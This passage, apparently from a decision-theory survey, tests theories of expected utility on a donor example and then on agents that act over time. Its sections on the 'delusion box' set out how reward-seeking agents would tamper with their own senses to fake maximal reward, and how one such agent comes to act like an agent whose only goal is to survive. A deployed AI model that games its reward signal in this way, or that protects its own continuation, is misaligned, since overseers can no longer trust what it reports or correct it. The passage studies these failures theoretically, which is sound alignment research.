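Broome considers this a serious problem if Jeffrey's theory is about what we should do, but not if it is about what is good. It would be better for you if you acted nicely. The donor's gifts don't raise this problem as long as she thinks her choice isn't evidence about X. If only gullible people gave to X, and X was usually a fraud when gullible people supported it, she would have to decide whether to treat her own gift as bad news.

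In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) separate Jeffrey's framework from the rule for choosing. An agent can describe its beliefs and values in Jeffrey's way and still choose by a causal rule, which evaluates each act by what would happen if the agent intervened to perform it.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues argue that an agent that considers itself part of the physical world needs a framework that is both rich and austere. A rich framework contains every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself. An austere framework leaves out whatever the agent considers impossible.

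Savage's theory has neither property. "I will give to X" isn't an event, so the donor can't assign it a probability. She must also rank acts that she knows are impossible, such as one that starts a nuclear war if and only if it rains. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, "I will give to X" is a proposition, so she can assign it a probability, and she doesn't have to consider an impossible connection between rain and war.

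The argument for austerity is strong when the alternative is ranking contradictions, but weaker for things that an agent merely feels certain won't happen. The donor is certain that her report will read "protected", so "the report reads 'lost'" has no place in her ranking, and the theory can't evaluate a plan for that case. Savage lets her imagine such a plan, but he gives her no reason to prefer one to another, because the event is null.

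In the comments on the post, one reader worries about puzzles in which an agent does better by committing to a policy for situations it now knows are not real. Someone replies that what looks like reasoning about what might have been could be treated as a chance to learn for the future. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim to have solved every problem facing an agent that is part of its world, and Herrmann thinks the framework needs more to explain how an agent comes to see itself as controlling something.

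### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's utility function takes a complete description of the universe, in terms of its basic physics, and computes how good that universe is. Demski's alternative is still close to standard expected utility theory. The agent assigns values to propositions, and these values must be consistent with each other, but the agent doesn't need to calculate them from complete descriptions of the universe.

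Demski first objects that an agent rarely knows the basic physics of its universe. If the donor's utility were a function of the positions of particles, she would need a new utility function whenever physicists replaced particles with something else in their theories. But she values the forest, and she can do that without a theory of what trees are ultimately made of.

The donor might still have to refine her idea of a forest. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to model agents that refine their ideas by dividing coarse propositions into finer ones. She might divide "the forest is protected" into "the old trees survive" and "someone has replaced them with a plantation", and discover that she cares mostly about the old trees.

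Demski also objects to the requirement that utility be computable. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if anyone ever presses a button in an endless future, and 0 otherwise. No program can compute this from the full history, because after any number of rounds without a press, the button might still be pressed later. But the agent may still be able to calculate its expected utility. Suppose it thinks nobody will ever press the button with probability 0.2, and that the first press will come in round n with probability 0.8/2ⁿ. At the start, the expected utility is 0.8. After two rounds without a press it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and after three it is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

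Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that the problem about physics is real but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. Someone would still have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how their desirability changes with observation, and then prove that such an agent behaves well. She thinks the theory is unnecessary because a utility function can use the agent's own large-scale concepts, and the agent can learn physics as a detailed model of how large-scale things behave. Kosoy has developed a theory of this kind, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expected values with ones that allow for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. She acknowledges that it has limitations.

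Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and shows that assigning values to propositions doesn't always avoid the difficulty. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random, and the button is pressed in round n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of rounds. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually halts, which no program can compute. Utility functions like this may also leave the agent without a best plan. For example, if pressing the button first in round n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth 0, it is always better to wait one more round, but not to wait forever. Demski replies that the agent could try to limit its losses instead of finding the best plan, and that he wants a theory broad enough to allow preferences that people might really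 have.

In the same discussion, Demski suggested that people might value the existence of beautiful things whether or not anyone observes them, and that it is unclear which objects such a value is about. Kosoy found this too vague to make sense of, but could imagine an agent that valued wild nature because "wild nature" was one of its basic concepts. The donor's concern for the forest fits Kosoy's description, and Savage's theory can represent it if we describe consequences coarsely enough. So Demski's objection applies to utility computed from complete physical worlds, but not to every utility function that depends on unseen facts. Demski's approach is more useful for an agent whose concepts keep changing, because it can add detail without reaching a final description.

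### States that already contain a consequence

Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, propose a compromise that keeps Savage's states and consequences but ranks events instead of acts. They fix one act, so that each state also determines a consequence, and call such states comprehensive.

In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which will accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. These are the only consequences she cares about. She may still hope that Alice handles the paper instead of Bob, because Alice is more likely to accept it. The desirability of an event E is

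Σ u(c) · P(c | E)

where the sum is over the consequences c. This is Jeffrey's formula with definite consequences at the end of it.

Four of the seven axioms have close counterparts in the theories of Savage and Bolker, and a fifth requires only that the agent not be indifferent between all events. The other two concern consequences. If the agent knows which consequence occurs, further information must not change how good things are. And if the relative likelihoods of the consequences are the same given either of two events, the events must be equally good. A ranking satisfies all seven axioms if and only if some probability and utility represent it.

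An advantage of this model is that it lets us discover an agent's consequences, which Savage has to know before he starts. Suppose our donor has given to X, and an auditor checks X afterwards. "The audit is clean" has a desirability of 8.13, but "the audit is clean and X is honest" has a desirability of 9. Since adding information changed the value, a clean audit isn't a consequence for her. "The forest is protected" has a desirability of 9 whatever else we add, and no broader event has this property, so it is a consequence. The method doesn't require her to perceive it. The donor who values only her observations would be indifferent between all these events, because she has already paid and knows what will be in her report.

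We can't use the method to tell whether the donor cares about the forest or about X's honesty if the forest survives exactly when X is honest. To distinguish the two, we would need states in which, for example, X is honest but the forest burns down.

The probabilities are again not unique. In Samet and Schmeidler's numerical example, three consequences have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, and each has probability 1/3. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 give the same ranking of events. The second description moves probability from the worst consequence to the best, but it also reduces the gain in utility from the middle consequence to the best, and the two changes balance exactly.

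With only two consequences, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 that X is honest fits the ranking of a donor who has given to X, so we can't infer from her ranking how likely she thinks X is to be honest. But we can infer how likely she thinks a clean audit is if X is honest, because she is indifferent between "X is honest and the audit is clean, or X is not honest" and the same proposition with a hidden draw of probability 0.9 in place of the clean audit. We can find the 0.2 probability she gives to a clean audit if X is dishonest in a similar way.

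These are the error rates that we couldn't check with bets. Once we know them, we can infer from her bets on the audit that she gives probability 0.7 to X being honest. This still assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not X is honest, so we would get the wary donor's probability wrong.

### Choosing with only observations

Jeffrey's theory can handle the donor's observations without additions. After a clean audit, she compares "I give to X and the audit is clean", which has a desirability of 8.13, with "I give to Y and the audit is clean", which has a desirability of 7. This partly answers Kosoy's demand for an account of how values change with observation, though it doesn't explain how an agent should respond to an observation it had no proposition for.

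The choice between gifts is harder for Samet and Schmeidler, because they fix the act. The states could also specify which gift the donor makes, like the states Robert Aumann used in 1987 to describe games, where each player has to reason about what the others believe and do. The donor would then need probabilities for her own choices, as in Jeffrey's theory, and her probability that X is honest could again be anything between 0.28 and 0.84.

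Both theories also require a complete ranking. If the donor's propositions include how many leaves fell in the forest on a day a thousand years ago, she must compare every combination of leaf counts, gifts and audit results that she thinks possible. Kopylov's theorem requires less, since she can leave out events about which she has no opinion.

An outsider can also observe less of this ranking than of Savage's. The donor can choose between giving to X and giving to Y, but she can't choose whether X is honest. Samet and Schmeidler accept that both their ranking and Savage's depend on choices people only imagine, and hope that brain measurements and online data will make people's reports about those choices more reliable. The experiments they mention concern consumer goods, which people can at least receive. Measuring the donor's brain might show that the thought of a protected forest pleases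 her, but it would be much harder to tell whether she cares about the trees or about believing they are safe.

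## What changes when the agent acts over time on a stream of observations?

So far the donor has made one gift, sometimes after an audit. Most agents act many times, and what they observe often depends on what they have done. Savage's theory can describe such an agent without new postulates if we treat its whole policy as a single act.

### Policies as acts

A policy assigns an action to every history the agent might have. The state fixes how the world would respond to every possible sequence of actions, including what would happen out of the agent's sight. A policy and a state together determine one history and one consequence, so a policy is an act in Savage's sense, like the grape shopper's plan.

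Suppose an agent acts three times, with two possible actions and two possible observations each time. A policy specifies an action for the start, one for each possible first observation and one for each possible pair of observations, so there are seven choices and 2⁷ = 128 policies. A state specifies the observation that would follow each of the two possible first actions, each of the four sequences of two actions and each of the eight sequences of three. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 states, even if nothing hidden matters. The theorem requires the agent to rank every function from these states to consequences, though it can carry out only 128 of them.

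In Savage's treatment, an observation depends only on the state. When the agent acts over time, it also depends on the policy, since a donor who doesn't order an audit never sees the result of one. Each policy therefore has its own partition of the states, in which two states share a cell if the policy leads to the same history in both.

Like the grape shopper, the agent can wait and choose the best action given what it has observed, assuming it will also choose well later. This leads to the same behaviour as choosing the best policy in advance, as long as the agent updates its probabilities on what it observes and doesn't change its utilities.

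### From hidden facts to histories

An agent that values the world assigns utility to hidden facts, but we can always rewrite its problem so that utility attaches to histories instead. Let U(s, a) be the utility of what happens in state s if the agent takes the sequence of actions a over its whole life. The expected utility of a policy is the average of U over the states. If we group together the states in which the policy leads to the same history h, this average becomes

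EU(policy) = Σ P(h | policy) · u(h), where u(h) = Σ P(s | h) · U(s, a(h))

The first sum is over histories and the second is over states. The sequence of actions in h is a(h). So the utility of a history is the expected hidden utility given that history.

This only helps if u(h) is the same for every policy that could lead to h. It is the same because any two such policies take the same actions along the way, so they lead to h in the same states, those in which these actions produce these observations. This assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to the policy behind them.

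For the donor, reading "protected" after giving to Organisation X is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 before costs. Reading the same word after giving to Y is worth 10. Subtracting the payments of 1 and 3 gives 6 and 7 again.

No utility that depends only on what she reads can reproduce this. Such a utility would give "protected" the same value after either gift, so she would always prefer X, which costs 2 less. If we count her bank statement as an observation, we could attach the extra value to a payment of 3, which shows that she gave to Y. But if another organisation also charged 3 and did less for the forest, a gift to it would wrongly get the same extra value.

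A utility over actions and observations works, but it has the donor's prior built into it. Here are the values before costs for two donors who both value the forest at 10 and differ only in how much they trusted X at the start:

| History (the report always reads "protected") | Prior trust in X of 0.7 | Prior trust in X of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to X without an audit | 7 | 9 |
| Gives to X after a clean audit | 9.13 | 9.76 |
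| Gives to X after an audit that isn't clean | 2.26 | 5.29 |
| Gives to Y | 10 | 10 |

The two donors want the same thing, but their utilities over histories differ in three of the four rows. If we gave an agent the utilities in the first column and later found that its prior was wrong, we would have to correct its utilities as well as its probabilities.

Utilities over histories can also fit almost any behaviour. Suppose we pick a policy and give utility 1 to every history in which the agent follows it and 0 to every other history. That policy is then the best one, whatever the prior. Kosoy (2019) makes a similar point in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* about rewards that can depend on the history as well as the present condition of the world.

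### Partially observable decision processes

Engineers often describe problems like this as partially observable Markov decision processes. At any time the world is in one of several hidden conditions. When the agent acts, its action and the current condition determine the probabilities of the next condition and of what the agent observes. Engineers call these conditions "states", but they aren't states in Savage's sense, because they change over time and the agent can influence them. A Savage state would specify the starting condition and how every chance event would turn out after every sequence of actions.

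For example, suppose loggers have a 20% chance of destroying an unguarded forest in any year and a 5% chance of destroying a guarded one. The donor can pay for a guard, but she reads "protected" every year whether or not she pays. The probability that the forest still stands after two years is 0.64 if neither year was guarded, 0.76 if one was, in either order, and about 0.90 if both were. If a standing forest is worth 10 a year to her, the expected value of the second year is 6.4, 7.6 or about 9.0, although she reads the same reports in each case. To plan the third year, she needs only the current probability, not a record of which years were guarded.

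In the usual version of these problems, the agent perceives its reward. Kosoy lets the reward depend on the hidden condition without the agent perceiving it. The usual version is then a special case in which the observation includes the reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) also drops the assumption that a learning agent always observes its rewards.

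This causes trouble for the common learning method of treating unfamiliar actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, point out that if rewards are sometimes unobservable, an optimistic agent may settle for poor behaviour and never resolve its uncertainty. For example, a donor who optimistically gave to X every year would never read anything that made her less optimistic.

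### A filter on the report

The audit in our earlier example was worth 0.78 to the donor who values the forest and nothing to the donor who values her observations. But the second donor does value some information. Suppose the report is now accurate, and a year later each donor faces the same choice for a second forest. X is either honest in both years or in neither. Each donor can also install a free filter that makes every report read "protected".

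| Policy | Donor who values the forests | Donor who values her reports |
|---|---|---|
| No filter; give to X, then to X again if the report reads "protected" and otherwise to Y | 6 + 8.4 = 14.4 | 6 + 8.4 = 14.4 |
| No filter; give to Y twice | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Filter; give to X twice | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Filter; give to Y twice | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

Without the filter, the donors agree about everything. Both start with X because the first report will show whether X is honest, even though Y is better for the first year alone. When the filter becomes available, the donor who values the forests refuses it because it would lower the best she can achieve from 14.4 to 14. The other donor would give up as much as 3.6 to have it.

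The first donor refuses the filter because she has another decision to make. After her second gift, it would do her no harm. In terms of histories, "protected" is worth 10 to her after a gift to X without the filter and 7 with it, so her utility must depend on whether she installed it.

### The delusion box

The filter is a simple version of the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau described in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000 and that no real computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more prior probability, and maximises its total expected reward.

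Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into an inner environment and a box through which all observations pass. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other programs the box. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged, but the agent can program it to deliver any observation.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents. One is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is part of its observation. It programs the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1. Suppose the agent believes that the box exists with probability P, and that if the box exists, it would earn an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.77 if r is 0.7. They assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

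A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten real steps but the box can fake the necessary observations in five, the agent uses the box as soon as P is above 1/32. A prediction-seeking agent, whose goal is to predict its next observation correctly, programs the box to deliver something easy to predict.

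Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can't learn about the inner environment while the box is replacing its observations. Its utility for a history is the negative of the history's prior probability, so it assigns no utility to hidden facts as such. An agent that values only its history can therefore still want accurate senses, if it values surprise in that history.

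Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, not proofs. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent now acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the box gives it full reward as long as the agent's program stays intact.

### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that people don't usually judge how things are going by their current observations. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

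His agent first finds the single most probable model of its environment given its actions and observations. It then calculates the utility of its history as the expected utility of the hidden conditions in that model. This second step is the reduction to histories, applied to a model the agent has learned.

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three switches, s, r and v, which normally run through a fixed cycle of seven settings. At each step there is a 1% chance that s goes the wrong way. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it can overwrite what it sees. It gets utility 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. If it believes that r is on with probability p, its expected utility is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is close to 0 or 1. Overwriting its observations would stop it from noticing when s had gone wrong, and after 69 steps without looking, there is about an even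 chance that this has happened at least once. Hibbard proves that this agent never overwrites its observations.

This works only if the utility depends on the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent couldn't distinguish a setting it had seen from one it had written itself. Hibbard therefore sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, which he takes to concern utilities defined only by observations.

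He gives two examples but no general theorem. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model doesn't need further observations, so it loses this reason to protect its senses. The same is true of the donor after her last gift.

Using only the most probable model is also risky. If "X is honest" and "X is a fraud" are two separate models with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, Hibbard's agent would adopt the first and value giving to X at 9. It would then choose X, although giving to X is worth only 6 averaged over both models and giving to Y is worth 7. It avoids this mistake only if X's honesty is a hidden condition within a single model. Savage's agent averages over everything it is uncertain about, so it chooses Y in either case.

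Hibbard's agent also starts with a description of what it should care about and has to find something in its learned model that fits it. In his example the description is "the variable that is not observed", which picks out r because r is the only unobserved variable. A description like "John Smith is healthy" is harder to match. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps searching.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that an agent with a utility over hidden conditions may still tamper with its senses, because some such utilities directly favour self-delusion. Whether the agent is deluded is itself a fact about the world, so its utility can assign value to being deluded. The objection shows that it matters which hidden conditions the utility favours, but it doesn't refute Hibbard's example.

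An agent may also have a wrong model of its own senses. A donor who thought the filter corrected printing errors might install it to help the forest. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters too, such as trying to dry one's hair with a pistol. That is true, but the filter also removes the evidence that would correct the donor, whereas someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will soon discover the error if she survives.

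### Rewards the agent never perceives

Kosoy starts from a case much like the donor's, in which Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and may never see the result. Kosoy points out that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, as in the reduction to histories, changes a policy's regret. Regret is how far the policy falls short of what an agent could achieve if it knew the true environment from the start.

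In the donor's original problem, her regret without an audit is 8.4 − 7 = 1.4, which is the most that any observation about X could be worth to her. If we instead use the utilities over histories, 6 for X and 7 for Y, the regret is zero, because an agent that knew everything about the reports would still value the gifts at 6 and 7. Y is the better choice in both problems, but the regret in the rewritten one doesn't measure how much the donor loses through ignorance.

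People who study learning care about regret because they want to show that an agent eventually does nearly as well as if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy shows that this can be impossible when rewards are hidden. In her example, one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, but the agent doesn't know which, and it observes the same thing whatever it does. If it thinks the two possibilities equally likely and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, every policy has an expected total of 5. An agent that knew the right action would get 9.5. The uncertain agent maximises expected utility with any policy, but it can never learn to do better.

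To exclude such cases, Kosoy assigns rewards only to conditions that differ in their observable consequences. She also requires the reward for a mixture of conditions to be the average of their rewards, weighted by their proportions in the mixture. She proves that for any such reward that varies continuously, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the start of the experiment. The estimate is right on average, though any single result may be wrong.

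The donor's audit is such an experiment. Suppose she scores a clean audit as (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 1.14, and any other result as (0 − 0.2)/0.7, or about −0.29. If X is honest, the average score is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and if X is a fraud, it is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. Kosoy's theory therefore allows a reward for X's honesty even though no audit proves it. Karni and de Finetti required much stronger verification. If no audit or other evidence were possible, Kosoy's theory would exclude the reward, while Savage's would still allow it.

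An agent's experiments can interfere with what it wants. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets the machinery moving and ruins the paperclips. The agent should look occasionally to learn what the levers do, then keep the shutter closed, even though it won't see the paperclips it makes.

Kosoy proves that an agent can learn without perceiving its rewards if it can estimate them within a limited expected time. Her proof covers agents that see the state of the world but don't know what that state is worth, like a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. As the agent becomes more patient, its average regret per round goes to zero. If γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, the bound on this regret shrinks with the cube root of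 (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)). When the agent can perceive rewards, the bound shrinks faster, with the square root.

These rewards don't seem to allow for an agent that sacrifices itself, such as a robot bodyguard that blocks a bullet, because the agent can't run an experiment after it is destroyed. The same difficulty arises for a woman who makes a will, although Savage's theory covers her case.

### When the agent's hypotheses run out

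*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, which maximises reward, to utilities over whole histories. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations, and no general procedure can identify these programs in advance. The probabilities of the next observation may therefore add up to less than 1, a complication that Savage's theory doesn't have.

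Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest we could equally treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations, and judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across those distributions. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this value with the Choquet integral.

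The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A dangerous action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the observations stop with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward in round t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3 if the end of the observations means death. If it means ignorance, the worst possibility is that the agent gets the lowest reward, 1, from that round on. That adds 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the agent prefers the dangerous action. They prove that the two readings agree when no reward is negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards.

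They also prove that a best policy exists if utility is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly. Continuity rules out utilities like the one in the earlier button example, where pressing the button one round later is always better.

Continuity also matters when utility depends on a hidden fact. Suppose the donor audits X every year for ever, and we set the utility of her endless history at 10 times the probability that X is honest given all the results. With probability 1, the endless record shows whether X is honest, because the share of clean audits approaches either 0.9 or 0.2. But no finite number of results determines the long-run share, so this utility isn't continuous and the theorem doesn't apply. We can avoid the problem by adding up the forest's expected value each year, given the history up to that year, with less weight on later years.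 Kosoy's replacement for the hidden reward does this.

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death, and they acknowledge that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.

### When the set of states changes

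A policy chosen at the start covers only the possibilities the agent has thought of. Observations narrow these down, but an agent may discover that its whole description of the world was wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as separate objects. It would then face the problem Demski raised about utility defined by basic physics.

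An agent that values only its observations doesn't have this problem, because its observations are the same under either theory. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects.

De Blanc suggests translating the old utility function into the new model by matching the hidden states of the two models. With a good match, we can predict how an action changes the state of either model by translating that state into the other model, working out the action's effect there, and translating back. Matched states should also predict similar observations. He measures how far a match falls short of these two requirements and searches for the best one.

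In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best of ten searches for a way to match the new positions to the old ones matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, and matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about 1/2. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

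De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. It also uses only how conditions respond to actions and what the agent observes in them. If an agent cared whether an even number of leaves fell in the forest one day a thousand years ago, the method couldn't identify which of two new conditions was the "even" one, because swapping them would change neither the responses nor the observations. Kosoy's rewards don't need translating, because she defines them by what the agent could do and observe, but they can't take the leaves into account.

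*Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theorem to cases where the states and consequences an agent considers can both change. The agent may start to consider a possibility it had overlooked, or to distinguish possibilities it had treated as one. Six axioms, modelled on Savage's, hold if and only if the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and revises its probabilities and utilities by three rules. If awareness never changes, the result reduces to Savage's theorem for a finite number of consequences.

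Under one rule, events that the change doesn't affect keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the donor realises that X might be honest but incompetent, and gives this new state a probability of 0.2. Her probabilities for the old states fall from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.56 and 0.24. Another rule requires that enough probabilities, such as those of coin tosses, never change. This lets Dietrich weaken P6. The agent can have finitely many states at any one time, as long as it could divide them further by starting to consider more tosses.

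The remaining rule allows the utilities of unaffected consequences to change only in origin and scale. With two levels of awareness, we can always adjust one scale so that these utilities don't change, but with three or more this may be impossible. Suppose that when the donor thinks about forests and rivers, saving a forest is worth twice as much to her as cleaning a river. When she thinks about rivers and villages, cleaning a river is worth twice as much as protecting a village. When she thinks about villages and forests, the two are worth the same. Each pair of situations has only one comparison in common, so the rule allows these values, but no single scale fits all three situations. Dietrich concludes that the agent must revise its utilities as well as its probabilities.

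His rules barely constrain the values of new consequences. If the donor starts to distinguish a forest of old trees from a plantation, "forest protected" splits in two. Dietrich describes a stricter, "classical" agent, for whom the old value must be the average of the new ones, weighted by their probabilities. If she gave old trees a probability of 0.6, values of 14 for old trees and 4 for a plantation would fit her original value of 10. But Dietrich doubts that an agent could take account of distinctions it has never thought of. A donor who had never considered plantations may have given the value 10 to the forest she imagined, and may now value both real possibilities less.
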